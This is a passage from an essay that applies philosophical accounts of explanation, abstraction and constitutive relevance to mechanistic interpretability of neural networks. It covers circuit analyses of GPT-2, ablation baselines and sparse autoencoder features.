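$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\alpha x-\beta xy,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\delta xy-\gamma y$$

Here $x$ is the number of prey and $y$ the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate $\alpha$ and die in encounters with predators at a rate set by $\beta$. Predators multiply by eating prey, at a rate set by $\delta$, and die at rate $\gamma$. The same equations apply to lions and zebras as well as to spiders and flies, although the two pairs are physically very different.

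Strevens deals with such cases by allowing explanations to depend on a framework, a set of facts that the explainer takes for granted. An ecologist can treat the details of hunting as a black box, assume that predators catch prey at a certain rate, and use that assumption to explain the cycles. The cohesion requirement doesn't apply to the details inside the black box, because the explanation isn't about them. Strevens still holds that including those details would deepen the explanation. Angela Potochnik objects that the scientists who use these equations don't seem to regard them as shallow.

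A framework makes clear what someone has chosen not to explain, but it doesn't show that the choice was a good one, because explainers can put almost anything in a framework. For example, a researcher studying a neural network could take the output of an attention head as given and explain only what later layers do with it. That is acceptable if the question is about the later layers. But if the head does most of the computation that produces the behavior being explained, the explanation leaves out the interesting part.

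### When the coarse description is enough

Woodward's *Explanatory autonomy* (2018) offers a test that doesn't refer to fundamental physics. The test is part of an interventionist account of causation, on which $X$ causes $Y$ if some manipulation of $X$ would change $Y$, provided the manipulation affects $Y$ only through $X$. Many causal claims about one event can be true by this standard, and some are more informative than others.

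In a standard example from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at targets of any shade of red is shown a scarlet target and pecks. It is true that the scarlet colour caused the peck, but it seems better to say that the red colour did. Yablo explains this by saying that causes should be proportional to their effects, with neither too little detail nor too much. Woodward instead faults "scarlet" for giving too little information, because somebody told only about scarlet doesn't learn that the pigeon would also peck at maroon. In Woodward's version, proportionality means preferring, among true causal claims about the same effect, those that more fully show what the effect depends on.

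A complete table of shades, with "peck" or "no peck" beside each, does as well by that standard as the claim about red. Woodward accepts this. Proportionality permits the coarser variable without requiring it, and what makes the coarser variable permissible is a relation called conditional irrelevance. Fine-grained variables are irrelevant to an outcome, conditional on a coarser one, when they do affect the outcome but stop doing so once an experimenter holds the coarser variable fixed. For a system without randomness, let $u$ be the fine-grained state, $c(u)$ the coarse description of it and $E(u)$ the outcome. The requirement is then

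$$E(u)=E(u')\quad\text{whenever}\quad c(u)=c(u').$$

If a unit fires when its two inputs add up to more than 5, then inputs of 3 and 4 make it fire, and so do 6 and 1. Both inputs matter, since lowering either far enough stops the firing. But once the sum is fixed at 7, how it is split between the inputs makes no difference. An explanation of the firing can therefore give the sum and leave out the individual inputs. It could even leave out the exact sum and include only the fact that it exceeded 5, since any sum above 5 makes the unit fire.

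This condition is stricter than multiple realisability, the idea that different fine-grained states can underlie the same coarse one. Finding that 3 and 4 have the same effect as 6 and 1 shows only that two ways of reaching 7 are equivalent. The omission passes Woodward's test only if, for each possible sum, every way of reaching it has the same effect.

Now add a direct path from the first input to a later part of the network, so that the final score is

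$$y=10f+x_1,$$

where $f$ is 1 if the unit fires and 0 if it doesn't. Inputs of 3 and 4 give a score of 13, while 6 and 1 give 16. The sum is the same in both cases, so an explanation of the score that mentions only the sum leaves out something relevant. Whether the omission is legitimate still depends on the outcome. Suppose the inputs are never negative, and the question is only whether the score exceeds 8. If the unit fires, the score is at least 10. If it doesn't, $x_1$ is at most 5, and so is the score. For that question, the direct path can go.

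Woodward defines irrelevance by what would happen under interventions, because correlations can mislead. If the two inputs were equal in every example a researcher saw, a sum of 8 would always come with $x_1=4$ and a score of 14. The sum would predict the score perfectly, and the direct path would show up only when someone changed one input without changing the other to match.

Fine detail is rarely completely irrelevant, so Woodward allows weaker versions of irrelevance, in which the detail matters only in exceptional cases or outside the range of values likely to occur. Whether a small remaining effect is worth including then depends partly on the effort it takes to include it, though the size of the effect is a fact about the system.

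A more serious limitation is that a suitable coarse variable may not exist. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff call this possibility "model chaos". If every detail mattered at every scale, engineers would have to model a bulldozer's quarks. This is mostly not a problem in physics, because events at very different scales have little influence on one another. Woodward doesn't expect the same to be true in every subject. He thinks it plausible that facts about neurons affect many psychological phenomena even when the psychological variables are held fixed, in which case the best explanation of those phenomena would mix the two kinds of variable. Nobody can assume in advance that coarse variables alone will be enough to explain a neural network.

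Woodward's test is also weaker than some defenders of abstraction want, because it shows only that the coarse explanation is no worse than the detailed one. To favour the coarse explanation in practice, Woodward adds that we should compare only explanations that people can produce. Nobody can explain share prices in terms of particle physics, for example. When Richard Feynman said in the 1950s that he did not understand superconductivity, he already knew the physics from which it presumably follows, but he couldn't show how it follows.

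This addition doesn't apply to neural networks, because a computer can print every step from input to output, and Woodward counts a derivation as exhibited even if no human could follow it. The case for leaving out most of a network's arithmetic therefore has to be that the details are irrelevant or that human readers can't take them all in.

### How far down to go in explaining a gas

Gases are an example of how the test works over more than one step. Thermodynamics describes a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature. Statistical mechanics describes it as many moving molecules whose average behaviour produces those quantities. A finer description adds the molecular potentials, which specify how strongly two molecules attract or repel each other at each distance.

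Given the amount of gas, its volume and its temperature, it makes almost no difference to the pressure which molecule is where or how fast each one is moving. There are exceptions, such as a state in which every molecule flies parallel to the side walls and never hits them, but they are so rare that their probability is effectively zero. The potentials matter a little more. Van der Waals's equation corrects the ideal gas law for the space that molecules take up, $b$, and the attraction between them, $a$:

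$$p=\frac{nRT}{V-nb}-\frac{an^2}{V^2}$$

The kind of molecule has little effect on a gas's pressure unless the gas is dense. For one mole at 0 °C in 22.7 litres, the ideal law gives a pressure of 1 bar. The corrected equation gives about half a per cent less for carbon dioxide and slightly more for helium. In a one-litre vessel, the ideal law gives 22.7 bar, while the corrected equation gives about 20.1 bar for carbon dioxide and 23.2 bar for helium.

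The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to pose a puzzle for mechanists. They generally think that statistical mechanics explains a gas better than thermodynamics, because it describes what happens inside the gas. But they don't usually require an explanation to include the potentials, even though changing the potentials would change some of the gas's behaviour. Their standard of completeness has to justify moving from thermodynamics to statistical mechanics without also requiring the potentials. Conditional irrelevance seems to make the puzzle harder, since it would often permit stopping at thermodynamics.

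How much detail an explanation needs depends largely on what is being explained. As with the heated balloon, thermodynamic variables may be enough to explain why the pressure in a particular tank doubled, but an explanation of the gas law itself has to mention molecules. Explaining why carbon dioxide at high density has a lower pressure than helium also requires the intermolecular potentials. There is therefore no single correct level of detail for explaining "the behaviour of a gas".

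### Keeping the organisation and dropping the parts

In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013), Arnon Levy and William Bechtel defend describing how a mechanism's parts are connected while leaving out what the parts are like. Their main examples are network motifs, small patterns of connection that the biologist Uri Alon and colleagues found far more often in cells' gene networks than expected by chance.

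In one common motif, the feedforward loop, gene X switches on gene Y, and X and Y together switch on gene Z. If Z needs both, it responds only to a signal that lasts. When the signal arrives, X becomes active at once, but the protein made from Y takes time to build up. If this protein approaches a final level $Y_{\max}$ at rate $\alpha$, and Z needs it to reach a level $K$, the delay before Z switches on is

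$$T=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{1-K/Y_{\max}}\right).$$

If Z needs half the final level, for instance, the delay $T$ is $0.69/\alpha$. A signal shorter than $T$, such as a brief fluctuation, has no effect on Z. When the signal stops, X becomes inactive and Z switches off immediately. This explanation doesn't depend on which proteins are involved, and the same pattern of connections occurs in bacteria, in yeast and among the neurons of a worm.

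The pattern of arrows doesn't determine the behaviour by itself, however. If either X or Y can switch Z on alone, the same three arrows produce the opposite behaviour, with Z coming on at once and staying on for a while after the signal stops. What the loop does depends on how the inputs combine, and the length of the delay depends on $\alpha$ and the ratio $K/Y_{\max}$. Levy and Bechtel's approach therefore works only when the connections, together with a few facts about each, determine the behaviour. This matters for neural networks because every network of a given design has the same wiring diagram before and after training. The strengths of its connections distinguish a trained network, so an account of its organisation has to specify which connections are strong enough to matter and what they do.

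### Minimal models

In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice consider models that leave out or misdescribe nearly everything about the systems they explain. One is the lattice gas, a computer model of a fluid. Its particles move one step at a time on a triangular grid, in one of six directions, and collide according to simple rules that conserve their number and momentum. Real water molecules aren't confined to a grid or to six directions, but averaged over many particles, the model flows around obstacles much as real fluids do.

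The model shares the relevant features with water, such as the conservation of momentum. Batterman and Rice think that to understand why the model explains the flow, it is most important to know why those features are enough and why the differences between the grid and the water don't matter. Physicists answer such questions by studying a space of possible systems, including ones that don't exist, and showing that a large class of them behaves the same way at large scales. One method, renormalisation, repeatedly averages over small-scale structure and tracks which differences between systems survive. It explains, for example, why magnets and fluids behave alike near their critical points. (A fluid's critical point is the temperature and pressure at which the difference between liquid and gas disappears.) Their behaviour there depends on such things as symmetry and the number of dimensions,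 but very little on what they are made of.

Batterman and Rice's biological example is R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. If males are scarce, each male has more offspring on average than each female, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren. Sons then become more common until the advantage disappears. The result doesn't depend on who mates with whom or on how the species determines sex.

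Batterman and Rice deny that these explanations work by describing causes or mechanisms, but others have tried to fit them into causal accounts. Fisher's argument predicts equal total investment in sons and daughters, so if a son took twice the resources of a daughter, there should be half as many sons as daughters. Because changing the resources needed would change the sex ratio, interventionists can count parental investment as a cause of the ratio, even though it is abstract and the explanation doesn't trace individual births. Strevens also treats some explanations of this kind as causal. The dimension of space is a harder case for interventionists, since nobody can intervene on it.

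Batterman and Rice want to explain both why water flows as it does and why fluids with quite different molecules flow alike. Collisions between water molecules cause water to flow as it does. The similarity between fluids is a fact about a large class of systems, and the reason for it may be mathematical. A model can therefore describe real causes even though the argument for trusting it isn't causal.

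This rule for omissions is powerful but hard to apply. It lets researchers drop or replace anything that doesn't move a system out of its class, but they first have to establish what the class is. Physicists can do this for critical points, though in most other subjects researchers can only try some variations and see whether the behaviour persists.

### The case for keeping the details

Elliott Sober argued in 1999 that lower-level detail never makes an explanation worse. He was responding to Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg with one-inch sides that won't go through a round hole one inch across because its diagonal is about 1.41 inches. Putnam thought that listing the positions of all the peg's molecules would explain nothing. Sober replied that the molecules may interest someone else even if they don't interest Putnam, and that the longer account at worst "explains too much". He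 added that lower-level events produce higher-level ones, and that physics, unlike any other science, can in principle give all the causes of an event.

Lauren Ross's work on causes of disease suggests a problem for this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with one of Sober's own examples. Sober held that the particular carcinogens in tobacco smoke explain lung cancer more deeply than smoking does. But each carcinogen makes a difference to only some cases, while smoking makes a difference to most, so citing one carcinogen instead of smoking gives more detail but explains fewer cases.

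Bradley, in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, reconciles the two sides by dividing an explanation into a base, which gives the particular facts, and a link, which connects facts of that kind to the outcome. Suppose Bob's cough annoyed a conductor, and anyone else's cough would have done the same. "If someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" is a better link than "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed". It is also more informative, because it implies the statement about Bob but is not implied by it. Removing a detail from the "if" part of a conditional adds information. In the base, adding information means adding detail, so "Bob coughed" is better than "someone coughed". The best explanation combines the detailed base with the general link.

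The same goes for the unit that fires when its inputs sum to more than 5. "If the inputs are 3 and 4, it fires" is a weak link because it covers only one case, whereas "if the inputs sum to more than 5, it fires" covers every case. A complete record of a neural network's computation on one input has a fully detailed base, but it is a poor explanation because it contains no general link that a person can use.

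Bradley warns about links that look general but are empty. "Substances with the power to cause sleep cause sleep" is true of every sleeping pill but doesn't explain why any of them works. A researcher would make the same mistake by defining a "cat detector" as whatever makes a network output the word "cat", and then explaining that output by saying that the cat detector was active.

Bradley's view of the base is harder to accept. If more information is always better, then adding that Socrates held the cup of hemlock in his left hand improves the explanation of his death. Bradley accepts this, and imagines a listener who believes that a god rescues everyone who drinks hemlock with the right hand. That listener would be puzzled by the death until someone mentioned the left hand. But there is no such god, and the hand made no difference to the death. Mentioning it only removes the listener's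 false expectation. Craver and Kaplan's standard handles this case better because it admits only relevant factors.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that interventionist rules fail to pick out a level of explanation at all. Suppose a variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan, and a pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan. Each value of the cause then goes with one value of the effect, which was all that an earlier version of Woodward's proportionality required. Requiring the variable to cover every possibility excludes this variable but allows a worse one. If food, a tickle under the chin or an electric current in the brain would also make the pigeon peck, the explanation that best meets the requirements is that it saw red, or got food, or felt a tickle, or received a current. Franklin-Hall says that explanations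 at such a high level suffer from "explanatory hypoxia".

Woodward replies to the scarlet-and-cyan case with the reformulated proportionality rule, since the scarlet-and-cyan variable leaves out what happens with all the other colours. Woodward replies to the list of alternatives by arguing that colour and tickling are separate variables, because an experimenter can set each without the other. A blindfold would stop the pigeon from responding to red but not to tickling. Merging the two into one variable loses that information, so the rule counts against it. This seems a good answer, but it still allows both "red" and the complete table of shades.

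The deeper problem is how to choose the parts, which Franklin-Hall raises against the mechanists in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*. One could divide a neuron into four large chunks from one end to the other. A chemical signal changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases a chemical. Every statement in this account is true and causal, yet nobody would accept it as an explanation of how neurons work. The chunks even pass the mechanists' usual experiments, since changing one can change what the neuron does, and setting off the neuron changes each of them. The four blocks made by cutting a neural network after every quarter of its layers would pass too.

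Franklin-Hall also identifies a "stop problem", much like Kohár and Krickel's difficulty about where relevance ends on the way down to quarks. Mechanists think that opening a black box improves an explanation, so those who want to stop one level down must say what they gain by stopping, or at least why they lose nothing. Conditional irrelevance can show that they lose nothing for a particular question. But it doesn't rule out the quarter-neurons, because it tests whether a coarse description is sufficient, not whether it divides the system in an illuminating way.

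### Defending a falsehood

An abstraction is justified if the missing detail is irrelevant enough to the question. An idealisation needs a further defence because it includes something false. Not mentioning the size of gas molecules isn't an error, but anyone who calculates the pressure by assuming that they have no size needs to show that the true size would give nearly the same answer. It would in a 22.7-litre vessel, but in a one-litre vessel of carbon dioxide, assuming that the molecules have no size and don't attract each other makes the calculated pressure about 13 per cent too high.

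Strevens defends idealisations by arguing that their false parts concern only things that make no difference to the outcome. On this view, an idealisation can be more informative than leaving the detail out. When a modeller sets the size of molecules to zero, for example, the reader learns that size doesn't matter here. This defence works for a thin gas, but it doesn't cover idealisations that misdescribe something important because the truth would be too hard to model, as when an economist assumes that people have perfect information. Such a model may still predict well or show how one factor works in isolation, but those are different merits, and someone who relies on them should say so.

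A simplified account of a neural network can depart from the truth by being abstract or idealised. It is abstract if it doesn't mention a group of weakly active units. If it instead treats their activity as exactly zero and calculates the output from that, it is idealised, and its author has to show how far the calculated output differs from the real one.

### Networks as models of brains

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins propose a standard of abstraction for explanations that use artificial networks as models of the brain. The internal activity of some networks trained to recognise objects predicts the activity of neurons in the visual areas of monkeys. Critics object that the networks leave out most of what is known about real neurons, and that no artificial unit corresponds to a particular cell. Under Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement (3M)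 that a model's variables correspond to parts of the mechanism, it is unclear whether such networks explain anything about vision.

Cao and Yamins call their revised requirement 3M++. Under 3M++, a description of the brain must be abstract but still detailed enough to run, so that the model, given a picture, produces both internal activity and a response. Researchers must also match the model to a brain the way they match one animal's brain to another's. Two monkeys don't have corresponding neurons either, so neuroscientists compare whole populations of cells, for instance by predicting each neuron in one animal from a weighted combination of many neurons in the other. Cao and Yamins argue that if this is good enough to show that two monkeys share a mechanism, it should be good enough for a monkey and a model.

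This gives a practical way to decide what to leave out. If a detail varies freely between healthy animals, the explanation can omit it. Boone and Piccinini's argument about rats is similar, but here the comparison between individuals sets the standard. The weak point is the matching, because a flexible enough combination of enough units can predict almost anything, including the activity of a system that works differently.

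The proposal concerns whether a network can explain a brain, not how to explain the network. A network could meet the 3M++ standard as a model of a monkey's visual system even if nobody could say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

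## Choosing the behaviour, the comparison and the parts

To explain the network itself, researchers have to decide which behaviour to explain, what to compare it with, and what to count as a part. These choices determine what a complete explanation would contain. Researchers make them partly in the details of an experiment, such as which prompts they use and what they replace a removed component with.

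### One sentence, one template or one ability

Most readers would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, usually does the same. Wang, Variengien and colleagues call this task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. In 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name.

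The example could illustrate at least three phenomena. The first is the model's response to this particular sentence, which might depend on what it has learned about the name "Mary" or about shops. The second is its response to the template, whatever names fill it. An explanation of that response can't rely on anything specific to "Mary". The third and broadest is the ability to keep track of people in a text, including texts with pronouns, several characters and recurring names.

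An explanation of how the model completes the template may not cover its general ability to track names. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice and choosing the other one. They then added a sentence that mentions Mary again before John gives something away, so that both names occur twice. The model now gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, this happened only 0.4 per cent of the time, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Detecting a repeated name accounts for much of what the model does with the template, but it can't fully explain name-tracking, because the model still favoured the right name in 77 per cent of the passages where both names occur twice.

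The template may also be too broad. A 2026 study by Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt in this task and found that the circuits fell into families. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) attribute the families to differences between the templates, but they also show that different circuits needn't mean different mechanisms. They studied a copying task in which a sequence such as A B C D appears, A B C appears again later, and the model has to produce D. They sorted the items by how often each occurs in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five models.

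Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the models process rare and common items differently. The circuits for rare items were larger than those for common items and had different connections, but connections that appeared only in one group's circuit also helped with the other groups. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most groups gave at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

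A practical way to decide whether two ranges of inputs belong to the same phenomenon is therefore to check whether an explanation of one also works for the other. But this check can only find differences at the level of detail being compared. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared connections between whole components, so they could have missed differences in the features inside a component.

### The score as a contrast

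A language model assigns every possible next word a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Wang and colleagues mainly scored GPT-2 by the margin between the two names:

$$m=\ell_{\text{Mary}}-\ell_{\text{John}},\qquad \frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}=e^{m}.$$

Here $\ell$ is a word's logit and $P$ is its probability. The average margin was 3.56, and a margin of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

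Researchers who use this score are explaining why the model says "Mary" rather than "John", which is the kind of contrast that Craver and Kaplan require. Suppose an attention head raises the logit of every name by 2 because a name seems likely to come next. The logits of "Mary" and "John" both go up by 2 and the difference between them stays the same, so the head doesn't belong in the explanation. But GPT-2 gave the right name an average probability of only 49 per cent, which leaves about half for other words. The same head would help to explain why the model says "Mary" rather than "the", and a researcher who used the probability of "Mary" as the score would find that the head matters.

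### What to put in place of a part

An ablation also involves a comparison, because the experimenter has to replace the component's activity with something. Suppose a component has activity $a$ on some prompt and adds $wa$ to the margin, where $w$ is a fixed weight. If the experimenter replaces $a$ with $r$, the margin falls by

$$\Delta m=w(a-r).$$

Let $w=1$ and $a=5$. Replacing the activity with zero lowers the margin by 5. If the component's average activity on similar sentences is 4, replacing it with the average lowers the margin by only 1. If its activity on some other prompt is also 5, swapping in that activity doesn't change the margin. Comparing the two prompts therefore doesn't reveal the component's contribution, however much the network relies on it in both.

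Wang and colleagues avoided setting a component's activity to zero because zero is an arbitrary value. Later parts of a network may rely on the component's usual level of activity as a constant, so setting it to zero can disturb them for reasons unrelated to the task. Replacing the activity with its average over a set of sentences removes whatever varies across them but keeps whatever they share. All the task's sentences repeat a name, so an average over them would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the model uses to find the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". They computed a separate average for each template to preserve the grammatical information.

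Swapping in activity from one other prompt allows a narrower comparison. If the other prompt has Mary giving the drink instead of John, both prompts repeat a name. A head that signalled only that some name was repeated would be equally active in both, so it would appear irrelevant, although it would appear relevant if the other prompt had three different names.

Wang and colleagues found four heads that matter under one comparison but hardly at all under another. The heads act at the second "John" and pass information to later heads, which steer the model away from the repeated name. This information could concern which name was repeated or where it first appeared. When the experimenters replaced the four heads' output with output from sentences with altered position information, the margin fell by at least 88 per cent of the amount it fell when they replaced the later heads' output. When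 they used output from sentences with different names in the same positions, it fell by less than 8 per cent of that amount. The four heads therefore help to explain why the model avoids a name in one position rather than another, but hardly explain why it avoids "John" rather than some other name in that position.

Whether a circuit seems to work can depend on what replaces the activity outside it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes circuits found by swapping in activity from an altered prompt. On a task of completing program documentation, circuits from two models scored 0.00 when averages were used instead, while a circuit from another model still scored 0.92. Circuits that still worked when the replacement changed generally contained most of the network's connections. A circuit that fails with a different replacement may still correctly describe the difference between two prompts,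 but it depends on the rest of the network being in roughly its usual state.

Other results are less sensitive to the choice of comparison. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) examined models trained on protein sequences and found that different altered inputs gave circuits of different sizes with a shared core. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to give sums that were one too high. Disabling certain attention heads made it return to ordinary addition, whether their outputs were replaced with zero, an average or a value chosen for each example. A researcher who claims that a part matters in general, and not just for one contrast, should be able to show similar agreement across comparisons.

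### When a part belongs to the mechanism

The best-known test of constitutive relevance is mutual manipulability, from Craver's *Explaining the Brain*. A part's activity is relevant to what the whole does if changing the part's activity can change the whole's behaviour, and vice versa. If neither is possible, the part is irrelevant. For example, a roundworm backs away when someone touches its head. Silencing a particular touch-sensitive neuron interferes with the retreat, and touching the worm makes that neuron fire. Craver used the test to exclude side effects, such as the increase in blood flow in the brain when someone does a mental task. Preventing the increase wouldn't stop the person doing the task.

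The second half of the test has a logical problem. Craver required interventions in Woodward's sense, which affect the outcome only through the thing the experimenter changes. But the worm's retreat consists of the activity of its parts, so any change to the retreat is already a change to some of those parts. An experimenter therefore can't change the retreat first and so cause a change in the neurons.

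Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, responded by describing a phenomenon as a process that leads from an input to an output. The experimenter touches the worm, which is the input, and doesn't need to act on "the retreat" as a whole. According to this account, a part is relevant if it is causally between the input and the output. Four conditions together are enough to show this:

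- Preventing the part's activity while supplying the input changes or prevents the output.
- Stimulating the part produces the output.
- Supplying the input produces the part's activity along with the output.
- The activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all these experiments.

The last condition rules out misleading combinations. For example, brushing a worm's head makes its touch neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill that neuron, but brushing the head can't kill it.

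Craver and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient but not necessary. One kidney can do the work of two, so removing one may change nothing even though both are part of the mechanism. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the axle between the pedals, is also part of a mechanism but doesn't meet the conditions. The bicycle won't work without it, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket and nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating it.

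Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that this gives up the purpose of the original test, which was to ensure that an explanation includes all and only the relevant parts. A part that fails the new conditions may or may not belong in the explanation. They also argue that the bracket isn't causally between pedalling and moving, since pedalling has no effect on it. If everything that merely has to be in place counts as a part, then gravity and the friction of the road count too.

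Their most useful objection for someone studying a network is an example in which a part passes every condition even though the input never influences the output through it. The part responds to the input only in circumstances where the output doesn't depend on the part. An experimenter who tests these two links in different circumstances will wrongly conclude that the input influences the output through the part. In a language model, this could happen if someone recorded an attention head's response on one set of prompts and used another set to test the effect of removing it.

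Baumgartner and Casini prefer a definition based on whether a phenomenon can be separated from its parts. They count a part as a constituent if it belongs to a smallest set of parts such that anything that changes the phenomenon also changes at least one member of the set, however many further causes one considers. This definition includes both kidneys and excludes the bracket. It also suggests a way to challenge a list of a network's parts, by looking for something that changes the behaviour without changing any listed part. But much depends on what counts as the phenomenon. If it is only the network's answer, the last layer alone forms such a set, because nothing can change the answer without changing that layer's activity.

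Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that the 2021 account turns constitutive relevance into an ordinary causal relation, but doesn't think this undermines mechanistic explanation, because the experiments still reveal complex causal structure. This seems right for neural networks, since the practical question is which components carry the prompt's influence to the answer.

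Disabling a part, or ablation, usually tests whether the behaviour depends on that part, but not whether the part responds to the prompt. In a network, the experimenter can easily test the second link by changing the prompt and recording the part's activity. An interchange intervention tests both links together. If replacing a head's activity with its activity from another prompt changes the answer, the head must respond to the difference between the prompts, and the answer must depend on the head while the rest of the network is processing the original prompt. The replacement is also a value that the head actually takes, whereas zero may not be.

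A component that produces the same output for every prompt is like the bottom bracket. Setting its activity to zero may ruin the network's answer, but swapping its activity between prompts has no effect. Craver and colleagues would count such a component as part of the mechanism, while Baumgartner and Casini would not. A researcher can avoid this disagreement by stating which difference in behaviour they want to explain. The component may help explain why the network works rather than failing completely, but it doesn't help explain why one prompt gives "Mary" and another "John".

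Researchers can also swap activity in either direction. Putting a part's activity from an altered prompt into the original run tests whether the part is needed, while putting its original activity into the altered run tests whether it is enough to restore the original behaviour. If either of two heads can supply a name, each is enough but neither is needed, whereas if the network requires both, each is needed but not enough on its own.

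### Heads, neurons and weights as units

Before running any of these tests, someone has to divide the network into parts. In transformers, the obvious large units are attention heads and MLP blocks (the groups of neurons in each layer), and the obvious small units are individual neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared large and small units on six tasks, including addition, the indirect object task and science questions. Their five main models each had 234 to 1,188 heads and blocks, and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

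For each of 1,000 examples of a task, researchers selected the 10 per cent of units that seemed to contribute most. They then measured what share of each example's selected units were also selected in at least half the examples. With one method of estimating contributions, the median share was 88.6 per cent for heads and blocks but only 3.9 per cent for neurons. Although heads and blocks were selected much more consistently, they were hardly specific to the task. Disabling a task's own heads and blocks reduced accuracy on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling those selected for another task. But disabling a task's own neurons did far more damage than disabling another task's.

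A list of heads and blocks may thus consist largely of parts the network needs for almost any task, so Li and Subramani conclude that these units are too coarse to isolate how a model does a particular one. They conclude that neurons are too fine to describe a task in general, because a list of neurons can be specific to the task but miss most of what happens on a particular example. Their preliminary results suggest that learned features don't combine the advantages of the large units and the neurons.

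Researchers can also treat parts of the weights as units. An attention head has one combination of weights that determines which earlier words it attends to and another that determines what it passes on. Wang and colleagues isolated the second combination in three heads that seemed to copy names and applied it to many names directly. The input name was among the output's five highest-ranked words in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. Because the weights are the same for every prompt, this result describes what these heads would do with any name they attended to. It doesn't show when they attend to a name, which depends on the activity that a particular prompt produces.

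The boundaries that engineers draw may also be the wrong ones. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out that the same computation can be spread over more or fewer layers, so the division into layers is partly arbitrary. They propose rewriting a network as simpler pieces that together compute the same function.

### How sparse autoencoders find features

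Learned features are an attempt to find better units than neurons by looking for useful directions in the network's activity. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, called a dictionary. Let $\mathbf x$ be the list of activations at one place in the network. The autoencoder first calculates how strongly each feature is present and then uses those strengths to rebuild the activity:

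$$\mathbf f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf x+\mathbf b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf d_i+\mathbf b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the strengths $f_i$ from being negative and makes most of them zero. Each feature has a fixed direction $\mathbf d_i$, and the rebuilt activity $\hat{\mathbf x}$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights $W$, the constants $\mathbf b$ and the directions to make the following quantity small:

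$$\lVert\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}\rVert^2+\lambda S(\mathbf f).$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second is a penalty for using many features, where $S$ might be the sum of their strengths and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. This procedure doesn't specify what a feature should mean, so researchers work that out afterwards, often by reading the texts on which the feature is active.

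The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and a larger dictionary often divides one feature into several, which is called feature splitting. In one case, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

Larger dictionaries can also merge separate features into one. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, but a blue square needs two of them at once. With nine features, one for each combination, a blue square needs only one. The penalty for using many features at once can therefore favour the nine combinations, even if the network computes colour and shape separately.

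### Testing whether learned features are basic units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough dictionary would reveal a network's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't divide into smaller units). They used eight autoencoders with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, and two trained on the larger model Gemma 2 2B.

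To test completeness, the researchers inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A feature that made the rebuilt activity more accurate had added something the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it less accurate was repeating information already there. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used the similarity between directions to predict which features were new. In the second-smallest dictionary for GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary had therefore missed some information altogether, as well as describing other information more coarsely.

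To test whether features were atomic, they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It described each of the 49,152 original directions using about four of its own 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, divided into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, was given descriptions of the pieces and picked the correct original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

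These results count strongly against treating any one of these dictionaries as a complete list of basic units. The evidence that features can be divided into smaller ones is less decisive. The second autoencoder accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation among the original directions, so the Einstein feature may contain something beyond its pieces. The method that produced the pieces was also designed to use few features, like the first, so the pieces may not be basic either. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task, but they don't claim that canonical units are impossible.

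### The search for one true decomposition

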